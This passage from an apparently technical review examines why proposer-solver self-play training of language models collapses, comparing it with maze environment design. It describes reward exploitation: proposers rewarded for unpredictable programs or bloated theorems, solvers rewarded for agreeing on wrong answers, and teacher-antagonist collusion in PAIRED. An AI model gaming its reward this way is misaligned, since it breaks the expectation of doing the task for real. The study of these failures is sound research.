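Variety is harder to measure in text than in a grid. By a measure based on wording, 300 of OPT-Zero's stored problems were as varied as 244 completely different texts, compared with 178 for 300 problems from a dataset built with another language model. But OPT-Zero's prompt asks for stories from surprising domains, so two problems can be worded quite differently and still have much the same mathematics.

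In PAIRED, building a maze and walking through it are separate skills, learned by separate networks. Some language model systems instead use one network as both teacher and student, and whether this helps seems to depend on the system. Jiang, Wu and colleagues credit sharing with passing skills between the roles. When Huang and colleagues tried it in R-Zero, the recorded answers were less accurate from the first round and performance peaked earlier than with separate networks.

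### When a wrong answer counts as right

The biggest difference is that a student can be rewarded for a wrong answer when a maths problem is invalid. An impossible maze wastes training time, but the student gets no reward for failing, because the simulator gives one only for reaching the goal.

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 15, but six of the solver's ten answers are 12 and four are 15. R-Zero records the majority answer, 12, as correct. The proposer earns 0.8 before any repetition penalty, and the question passes the gate. If the solver's answers split the same way during training, GRPO gives each wrong answer an advantage of +0.82 and each right one −1.22, so the update makes the solver more likely to answer 12. The success rate v can't be used to detect the error, because it is 0.6 whichever answer is correct.

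Such errors are common. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o to check samples of R-Zero's recorded answers and found that 79% were correct after the first round and 63% after the third. The gate removes some ambiguous questions, because the solver's answers to them tend to vary, but it cannot catch a mistake that the solver makes consistently, which is one reason such training can collapse.

Python removes this risk for deduction tasks, since the recorded answer is by definition whatever the program returned. Gurobi removes only part of it, because it solves the formal model and nothing directly checks that the story describes the same model. If the formal model in the factory example gave product A 2 hours of labour instead of 4, Gurobi would correctly return $250, and a solver that gave the story's correct answer, $177.50, would be marked wrong. Jiang, Wu and colleagues rely on the prompt and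 the solver's success rate to keep stories and models consistent.

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and ranked training signals from formal verifiers, the strongest, down to a model's assessment of itself. They observe that stronger signals go with stronger demonstrated self-improvement. In Huang and colleagues' direct comparison, however, R-Zero beat Absolute Zero in maths on all four models, even though some of the answers R-Zero trained on were wrong. But R-Zero practised maths questions and Absolute Zero practised code, so the choice of subject may have mattered more than how answers were checked.

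### Regret, requested difficulty and progress

In one respect, regret is easier to measure here than in a maze. If a problem is valid and its recorded answer is correct, the solver's regret is its failure rate, which worked well as a score for Rutherford and colleagues when every level was solvable.

However, a valid problem can be far too hard to solve. A program might scramble its input so thoroughly that nobody could recover it from the output. The regret on that abduction task would stay at 1, and a proposer rewarded for true regret could keep setting tasks like it. Absolute Zero avoids this by giving no reward for tasks with no successes, so it also gives none for tasks just beyond the solver's ability.

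*SPADE*, discussed earlier, rewards regret directly. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), like PAIRED, uses the difference between two returns, but both come from the same solver. The proposer's reward is the solver's accuracy with tools minus its accuracy without them. A question solved 70% of the time with tools and 20% without earns 0.5, while a question that is always solved or never solved, with or without tools, earns nothing.

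The purpose differs from PAIRED's, though, because the solver that the researchers want to use is the one with tools, which does better than the other solver, whereas in PAIRED the agent they want to use does worse. The reward therefore favors questions where tools help, and it is highest when the solver always succeeds with tools and always fails without them. If every training attempt at such a question may use tools, they all succeed, so GRPO gets no gradient from it.

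*DARC* (Fan, Ye and Lin, 2026) uses a target similar to the setter's requested feasibility. Its proposer receives a document and a target success rate τ, and writes a question about the document. If a fixed solver's success rate on the question is D, the proposer's reward is 1 − |D − τ|, or −1 if the document does not support the question. With a target of 0.5 and an actual rate of 0.3, the reward is 0.8. The recorded answer is chosen by a vote among attempts made with access to the document, while the solver in training sees only the question. This access should make the majority answer more reliable than R-Zero's. Across three models and nine benchmarks, the average gain was 10.9 points.

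A teacher could also be rewarded for the student's measured progress, as in Matiisen and colleagues' method. Zhao and colleagues describe their proposer's reward as capturing how much the model should improve by training on a task, but they measure its success rate before training. Measuring improvement would require training on each proposed task and then testing the solver again. Foster and colleagues' theorem gives some support for using the success rate instead, but it provides only an upper limit on improvement.

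### Borrowed designs and independent ones

The direct influence of environment design is clearest in two of these papers. Foster and colleagues present their method as an application of environment design, and one of them, Jakob Foerster, also co-wrote the JaxUED library. Zhao and colleagues compare their proposer's reward to one from asymmetric self-play and cite PAIRED, POET and Goal GAN among the methods that invent tasks for an agent. Fan and colleagues also cite asymmetric self-play.

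Huang and colleagues name none of these methods in their review of related work. They base their argument for a 50% success rate on research on training reasoning models, which gives a lower bound on how far the solver is from an optimal one. That bound is proportional to p(1 − p), so they arrived at the learnability formula through a different argument. Jiang, Wu and colleagues trace their design to the game-playing system AlphaZero and to earlier self-play with language models, including Absolute Zero and R-Zero, so they may have picked up some ideas from environment design second-hand. By October 2026, researchers had extended self-written training tasks to games and agents, according to the literature review in *LongZero* (2026).

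## Why proposer-solver training collapses and what prevents it

Proposer-solver training often improves a language model for a few rounds and then makes it worse. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran ten rounds of R-Zero, which records the solver's majority vote as the answer to each question. A 4-billion-parameter model's average on seven maths benchmarks rose from 46.2 to 49.1 by round three, then fell to 34.6 by round ten. Researchers have traced such declines to several faults, and fixing one often leaves the others.

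### A proposer that aims at a moving target

Fan and colleagues built DARC, the system with requested success rates, around a fault that they illustrate with a toy model. The solver has an ability φ, each question has a difficulty τ, and the probability of success is a logistic function of the difference:

v = σ(φ − τ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(φ − τ)))

The proposer's reward is −|v − ½|, which is highest when difficulty equals ability.

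If difficulty exceeds ability by 4, the solver succeeds 1.8% of the time, and eight attempts all fail with probability 0.982^8, or about 86%. When they all fail, a checker that has the right answer gives them the same reward, so GRPO gets no learning signal. The proposer's signal is also weak. Reducing the overshoot from 5 to 4 raises its expected reward by only 0.011, compared with 0.231 for reducing it from 1 to 0. The slope of the logistic curve at success rate v is v(1 − v), which is learnability, so in this model the proposer and the solver lose their signals together.

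Fan and colleagues' theorem is about smaller errors. Suppose the solver's ability is 0 and the proposer overshoots it by setting the difficulty to 0.5, so the solver succeeds 38% of the time. The proposer responds by lowering the difficulty to 0.4, while training raises the solver's ability to 1. The solver would now solve the old questions 62% of the time, but it solves the new ones 65% of the time, so the correction moved the success rate further from one half. Fan and colleagues prove that a small correction backfires like this whenever the overshoot is smaller than the solver's improvement. This shows that the proposer lags behind, but not that training must collapse, because the proposer can reverse direction in the next round.

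To look for this effect in practice, the researchers reproduced R-Zero and tested the solver from every round on the questions from every round. The fourth proposer's questions were easier for every solver than the third's, and the fifth's were harder again, although difficulty should have risen with each round. Solvers got 44% of the current round's questions right on average, with no trend towards 50%. This shortfall is weaker evidence than the swings in difficulty, because R-Zero trains its proposer to write questions on which half of the solver's answers agree, and the majority answer can be wrong.

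DARC trains the two models one after the other, so that neither learns against a model that is still changing. The proposer first learns to write questions that a fixed solver answers correctly 80%, 50% or 20% of the time. DARC then freezes the proposer, generates the whole set of questions, and trains the solver on them from easy to hard. The 4-billion-parameter model's average over nine benchmarks rose from 41.9 to 52.2, compared with 48.2 for R-Zero. Accuracy on validation problems rose steadily during training. An 8-billion-parameter model reached 56.3, about the same as a model trained on about 230,000 human-annotated questions (56.0).

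Questions written for the smaller model also raised the larger model's maths average from 63.3 to 70.9, so a useful curriculum evidently doesn't have to be tailored to the solver that trains on it.

However, decoupling doesn't account for all of DARC's gain. Ordinary next-word training on the same documents raised the smaller model's maths average from 53.1 to 62.9, most of the way to DARC's 66.7. Replacing the trained proposer with a general-purpose model of the same size lowered the maths score by only 1.2 points. The documents also improved the recorded answers less than the design suggests. When answers with and without the document differed in quality, the smaller model's answer with the document was better only 51% of the time, and only 39% of the time when the document was long.

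### What a strict gate prevents

A designer can intervene in the rewards or in the gate, the filter that decides which problems enter the training data. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, varied the two separately. A single 4-billion-parameter model wrote short Python programs with inputs and learned to predict their outputs, as in Absolute Zero's deduction tasks. The conditions were as follows:

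- With the gate on, a program enters the training data only if it runs and gives the same output twice. With the gate off, every readable proposal enters.
- The solver's reward is based on either truth or agreement. Under the truth reward, it earns 1 for matching Python's output. Under the agreement reward, it earns the share of its 16 attempts that gave the same answer, so an answer that appears ten times earns 0.625 whether or not it is right.
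- The proposer earns 1 minus the solver's success rate over eight attempts. Success means matching a reference answer, which is either the true output or the output that the proposer itself predicted.

The researchers repeated the experiment in an invented language with 15 operators, in which every accepted program outputs exactly one integer. The table gives final accuracy on test problems. Before training, accuracy was about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the invented language.

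| Gate | Proposer's reference answer | Solver's reward | Python | Invented language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | Truth | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | True output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Own prediction | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | True output | Truth | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Own prediction | Truth | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Own prediction | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

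Training in Python was stable under every reward tested, but only with the gate. In the invented language, truth-rewarded solvers stayed close to their starting accuracy even without the gate, so the gate was not necessary for every reward there.

The difference between the two languages suggests that the cause is programs whose output depends on chance or on details of the machine. Without the gate, the Python proposer wrote such programs, which don't exist in the invented language. For example, a Python program might print a set of words in an order that changes from run to run. The recorded output is then only one of several possibilities, so the solver can't learn to predict it.

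The proposer's reward made this worse. It is 1 minus the solver's success rate, even for programs the solver never predicts correctly, so unpredictable programs give the proposer the highest reward, as walled-off goals did for the minimax adversary. Pu and colleagues did not test a reward that drops to zero when every attempt fails, as Absolute Zero's does. Such a reward would discourage programs that the solver always gets wrong, but the proposer would still be rewarded for a program that prints the result of a coin toss.

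Solvers rewarded for agreement collapsed in both languages. If 10 of 16 attempts give the same answer, the update makes that answer more likely. Once all 16 agree, the reward is at its maximum and the gradient disappears. In the ungated Python runs, the solver's agreement reward exceeded its true accuracy by nearly 1.0 within about 200 steps, which means its attempts almost all agreed on wrong answers.

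### Why a truthful proposer can make things worse

When the solver's reward was agreement and the gate was off, the solver collapsed sooner if the proposer's reward used true outputs. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. In their explanation, a proposer with access to the true outputs writes clean, well-structured programs, and a solver can reach agreement most quickly on these. The true outputs improve the problems, but the solver's reward still doesn't use them.

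This explanation is incomplete, because the gate also limits training to clean programs, and with the gate on, the same pair of rewards reached 0.67. The finding also relies on how quickly two Python runs collapsed, and both ended near zero. In the invented language, the proposer that used true outputs did less damage, with a final accuracy of 0.38 compared with 0.18 for the other proposer.

### How much leakage a gate can tolerate

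Pu and colleagues also let a fraction ε of the failing programs through the gate while rewarding the solver for agreeing with the proposer's own predictions. At ε = 0.05, the gap between agreement and true accuracy on training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while test accuracy on the same kind of task barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at ε = 0.2, then fell to 0.004 at ε = 0.4. This collapse was not visible in the average over several kinds of test task, which was still slightly above its starting value at ε = 0.4. The gap on training problems is therefore the earliest warning, but measuring it requires some true answers.

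Opening the gate later did not help. In one run, the researchers kept it strict for 150 steps and then set ε to 0.05. After 500 steps, accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for a gate that stayed strict. Surprisingly, using the same ε from the start had done almost no harm, so results may vary considerably between runs.

A strict gate also limits the supply of new problems. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs entered the training data. The solver learned quickly for 160 steps, more slowly from stored problems until about step 440, and then stopped improving. Admitting more invalid programs didn't extend this learning, so the researchers suggest occasionally adding problems from outside.

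### Gates that let invalid questions through

R-Zero also has a gate, but it checks how many of the solver's answers agree, which is a poor test of whether a question makes sense. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, judge samples of R-Zero's questions. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in round one to 39.5% in round five. Only 27.6% of the questions that passed the gate in round five were valid, so the gate made the training data worse. The gate selects questions that split the solver's answers about evenly, and a question with two reasonable readings can produce such a split.

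The researchers then tested whether invalid questions harm training. They trained one copy of a model on 766 valid and 507 invalid questions, and another on the same set after GPT-5.6 Sol had repaired the invalid ones. The average maths score was 46.5 with the original set and 49.9 with the repaired set.

R-Quest, a proposer-solver system, first teaches the solver to reply "invalid" to flawed questions, using examples that GPT-5.6 Sol labelled. During self-play, a question fails the validity check if more than half of the solver's nine replies call it invalid, and the proposer then gets a negative reward. A second check rejects questions that repeat the type of another in the batch. R-Quest reached its best score, 51.9, in round ten. Performance collapsed late in training without the validity check, but without the repetition check it declined only mildly and stayed above that of the starting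 model.

By round ten, the solver caught 86% of invalid questions in a held-out set, but the published figures imply that it also rejected about 40% of the valid ones. Wrongly rejecting a valid question only wastes that question, so an overly strict gate is acceptable. The evidence is weaker because the same model labelled R-Quest's examples and judged the validity of its questions.

### Agreement on wrong answers

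Even a valid question harms training if its recorded answer is wrong. By round ten, R-Zero's majority answers to valid questions were right only 2% of the time, compared with 55% for R-Quest.

This can happen without a proposer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model that trained on its own majority answers to a fixed set of competition problems. Almost all of those answers were wrong from the start. The share of attempts that agreed with the majority rose towards 100% while accuracy fell to zero. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of wrong majorities rises sharply with difficulty, so the risk is greater on hard problems.

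*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), however, reports that training on majority answers moved a model in much the same direction as training on true answers. Randomly changing up to 30% of the true answers left that direction unchanged. On held-out problems, wrong majority answers also became correct about three times as often as they would through resampling alone. Each update combines many problems, so unrelated mistakes can cancel out while what the model learns from correct answers carries over.

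The two results are compatible if the solver's majority answer is initially correct on most questions. A proposer can make this condition fail, because it gets the most reward for questions on which the solver's answers disagree, and the majority answer to those questions is often wrong. In R-Zero, the majority answers used as training labels became less accurate from round to round, and their errors were systematic.

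Even a reliable answer key is not always enough to correct a mistake. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) lists three requirements for a direct correction: the proposer has to write a problem that involves the false belief, the recorded answer has to contradict it, and the solver has to succeed often enough for the problem to be kept. If the solver gives the right answer 5% of the time, eight attempts contain no success 66% of the time, and a filter on success rates will then discard the problem. The same filter protects the solver from problems with wrong recorded answers, so relaxing it would let more of those through.

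### Loss of variety that word counts miss

A proposer can also write valid questions of suitable difficulty that are nearly all alike. In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) followed R-Zero-style training for five rounds and found that the questions lost most of their variety between the first and second. The questions also became too easy. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the average agreement among the solver's answers rose from 0.71 to 0.92, well above the gate's upper limit of 0.7.

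Two common measures did not change: self-BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that questions share, and novelty rate, which counts questions that are far from all earlier ones in a numerical representation of their meaning. But estimates of the number of distinct question types, and of how much a model could learn from the questions, stopped improving after the second round.

Word overlap fails as a measure of variety because a question's wording and numbers can change while its solution stays the same. Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, found that R-Zero repeatedly generated the same problem, finding the smallest n that makes one polynomial divisible by another, with slightly different polynomials each time. R-Zero's repetition penalty has the same flaw because it clusters questions by wording. In Li and colleagues' sample of 200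 questions from round five, three types made up 59.5%, and this clustering split the largest type into 22 clusters. If one type filled 40% of a batch, the penalty would be 0.4 per question if the type formed a single cluster, but only about 0.02 if it were split evenly among 22. The penalty also trains the proposer to vary its wording, so low word overlap is weak evidence of real variety.

Dineen and colleagues' remedy is vocabulary dropout, which blocks a random 15% or 25% of the tokens the proposer can write, except those needed for formatting, and changes the selection every batch. The proposer cannot rely on one fixed wording because a blocked token has probability zero whatever the reward, whereas a large enough reward can outweigh an entropy bonus.

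At 8 billion parameters, ordinary training raised the solver's average only from 38.9 to 39.4, while blocking 25% raised it to 43.8. Two methods that slow the proposer's loss of entropy reached about 41.5. At 4 billion parameters, blocking 15% raised the average only from 38.3 to 39.3, and blocking 25% lowered it to 36.5. Dropout also hurt when a larger proposer wrote questions for a smaller solver.

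Blocking tokens makes some questions worse, but with an 8-billion-parameter model it yielded more usable ones. The number of questions that passed the gate rose from 510 to 1,408. The share of these with a correct answer fell from 32% to 23%, but the number with a correct answer roughly doubled, from 163 to 325.

Mishra's system, Prism, rewards variety of subject matter directly. It divides maths into 128 regions by grouping about 12,500 existing competition problems by meaning, and counts how often the proposer has visited each one. The reward is

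r = z(p) × (1 + 5 e^(−n_c / n̄))

Here p is the agreement among the solver's answers, n_c is the recent count for the question's region, and n̄ is the average count. The factor z(p) is highest at p = 0.75 and is zero outside the range 0.5 to 0.9. Because the two factors are multiplied, a question outside that range gets no reward, however rare its region. At p = 0.75, the reward is 6 for a question in an unvisited region, 2.8 in an average one and 1.03 in one with five times the average count. The counts carry over between rounds, whereas R-Zero's penalty uses only the current batch.

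The untrained model's questions covered 89 regions, R-Zero's covered 65 and Prism's covered 107. Prism uses the same regions to reward variety and to measure it, so some of its lead comes from the choice of measure. Prism beat R-Zero on all seven maths benchmarks, by 4 points on one. But on the 500-problem test used for tuning, the gain was only 1.4 points, or seven problems. Two of the four weights tried for the variety bonus did worse than R-Zero on that test, and a third did better by only one problem.

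More varied questions don't always produce a better solver. When Li and colleagues doubled the number of comparisons in R-Quest's repetition check, variety increased but the solver did worse. They suspect the stricter check removed harder versions of familiar problems that the solver still needed.

### A solver that stops exploring

When the solver loses entropy, the proposer can lose its training signal. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* examined this in formal theorem proving, where the program Lean checks every proof. A 7-billion-parameter solver attempted each of 3,323 target theorems eight times per round, while a proposer wrote simpler theorems related to the unsolved ones. The proposer received no reward for theorems that the solver never proved or for the easiest 30% in a batch.

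Suppose a theorem has two plausible lines of attack and only one works. A solver that tries each half the time succeeds in half its attempts. If training narrows it to one line, its success rate becomes 0 or 1, even though the theorem's difficulty has not changed. When the researchers trained the solver with CISPO, a relative of GRPO, its entropy fell quickly and its success rates bunched at 0 and 1. This left the proposer almost no problems with intermediate success rates to target, and it did not learn. In the long run, the solver did no better than one trained with CISPO without self-play.

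Changing the solver's objective prevented the collapse. Under the new objective, the solver learned only from correct proofs of theorems that it proved at most half the time. Its entropy remained stable, success rates stayed spread out, and the proposer learned. The researchers expect that an entropy bonus or a penalty for moving away from the original model could also make CISPO usable.

### Valid problems that teach little

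The same experiments show why validity and suitable difficulty are not enough. A proposer rewarded only for the solver's success rate learned to write theorems with long conclusions of many alternatives joined by "or". Eventually more than 80% of its theorems had this form, compared with less than 10% of the target theorems, and their conclusions were nearly ten times as long. Lean could check every proof, and the solver had more theorems of suitable difficulty to practise on than before. However, the solver proved fewer of the target theorems.

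The full method, Self-Guided Self-Play, adds a third role, the Guide, which is a frozen copy of the original model that scores each proposed theorem for clarity and for relevance to the target. The proposer's reward is the difficulty score multiplied by the Guide's score. The projected long-run share of targets proved was 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it. That difference is not much larger than the projection's uncertainty of about 1.1%, but the version with the Guide was ahead throughout training. When the proposer had neither the Guide nor an unsolved theorem to work from, self-play was no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. Building the Guide took some human judgment, since the researchers repeatedly inspected bad theorems and revised its instructions.

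They also tried a frozen proposer, which cannot learn to exploit its reward. Training with it beat ordinary reinforcement learning but did worse than using a trained proposer, because the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem the frozen proposer wrote. DARC also freezes its proposer, but trains it first, and its solver works through one prepared set of questions. Freezing is therefore reasonable for a short run, but a longer run needs a proposer that can keep up with the solver.

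*CompassPlay* (2026) measures usefulness another way. It rewards the proposer when training on its problem would move the solver's weights in nearly the same direction as training on reference problems.

### What longer runs have shown

Later results from 2026 mostly confirm that self-play gains run out, but they cast some doubt on whether a strict gate is enough. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran six self-training methods for 15 rounds. Accuracy rose, levelled off and then fell with all six, including Absolute Zero, which checks its problems by running code. Pu and colleagues' gated runs lasted at most 700 steps, so they may have ended before a similar decline.

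In the R-Zero run that Wang and colleagues examined most closely, accuracy peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and fell to 28.9% by round 15. The number of different correct solutions in eight attempts at each problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4. Reward variance, policy entropy and two measures of wording did not predict these declines.

Comparing consecutive rounds gave an early warning of collapse. The comparison used a very small language model trained on the previous round's questions and answers, and measured how much worse it predicted the new ones. A difference near zero means the new round contains almost nothing new. In all six methods, this measure fell below a preset threshold one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping training once the measure had stayed below the threshold for two rounds gave an average accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% without the rule. This was within a percentage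 point of the accuracy at the best possible stopping round. The rule limits the accuracy lost to further training, but it can't make the solver learn more.

*SQL-Zero* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, also found that later rounds did not add to the first gain. The proposer's output became less varied and the solver's training signal weakened. Each result comes from a single run, and the researchers could not tell what caused the plateau.

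Sharing one network between the proposer and solver may make stagnation more likely. In *PopuLoRA* (2026), a single model playing both roles was solving nearly all of its own problems within 200 steps, because it had stopped writing difficult ones. Separate populations of proposers and solvers kept adapting to each other, and their solvers had lower success rates in training but did better on held-out tests. Separate networks do not always prevent stagnation, though. Dineen and colleagues' proposer had its own network and still drifted towards easy questions.

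### Which failures also occur in mazes and car racing

No study has produced these failures in both settings under matched conditions, so the comparison below relies on the mechanisms that separate experiments suggest.

| Language models | Mazes, car racing and robots | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| The proposer's reward changes as the solver learns | The regret on a maze falls as the protagonist learns it | Same mechanism |
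| The solver fails every attempt | The goal is walled off, or the level is too hard for both students | Same mechanism |
| The proposer repeats a few types of question | The teacher's entropy collapses | Same mechanism, but harder to see in text |
| The solver stops exploring | The protagonist falls behind on easy tracks | Similar origin, opposite effect on the teacher |
| One model writes problems that it finds easy | PAIRED's teacher builds nearly empty mazes | Similar appearance, probably different causes |
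| Attempts agree on a wrong answer | The teacher helps the antagonist | Similar appearance only |
| Valid problems become needlessly complicated | Walls stand where no student goes | Partly similar |

Policy gradient narrows the range of tasks a teacher generates, both in mazes and in proposer-solver training. In mazes, the narrowing soon shows in the wall count. A proposer's problems can have different names and numbers but the same method of solution, so detecting the narrowing requires comparing how the problems are solved. An entropy bonus roughly doubled PAIRED's solve rate in mazes, whereas the two entropy controls on R-Zero's proposer improved the larger model by about 2 points and the smaller one hardly at all.

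When a student stops exploring, the effect depends on how the teacher earns its reward. In car racing, the antagonist could still drive the track that the protagonist failed, so regret stayed high and PAIRED's teacher kept earning a strong reward for setting the same, wrong kind of track. In theorem proving, there was no second student, and the proposer earned nothing from a theorem that the solver always failed, so it had almost no reward. In both cases, the student needs to explore more, but it can copy a better student only where one exists.

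Easy problems also have different explanations. PAIRED's teacher earned almost nothing from nearly empty mazes and kept building them because it had stopped trying other designs. *PopuLoRA* attributes its single model's easy problems to the same network both proposing the problems and determining how difficult they were. That explanation cannot apply to PAIRED, which used separate networks.

The solver's attempts come to agree on wrong answers by themselves, as the experiment without a proposer shows. R-Zero's proposer gains nothing when every answer agrees, because its reward is highest when half of them do. This differs from the collusion that Dharna and colleagues describe, in which PAIRED's teacher made a robot's task easier for the antagonist and both gained from a larger difference in returns.

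Agreement on wrong answers is the clearest new failure, since a maze simulator never rewards a student for failing. A solver trained on its own votes can earn the maximum reward while getting every answer wrong, and further training then makes the error harder to correct. Needless complication is also partly new, because a theorem can always be given another clause, while a grid of 169 squares limits how complex a maze can become.
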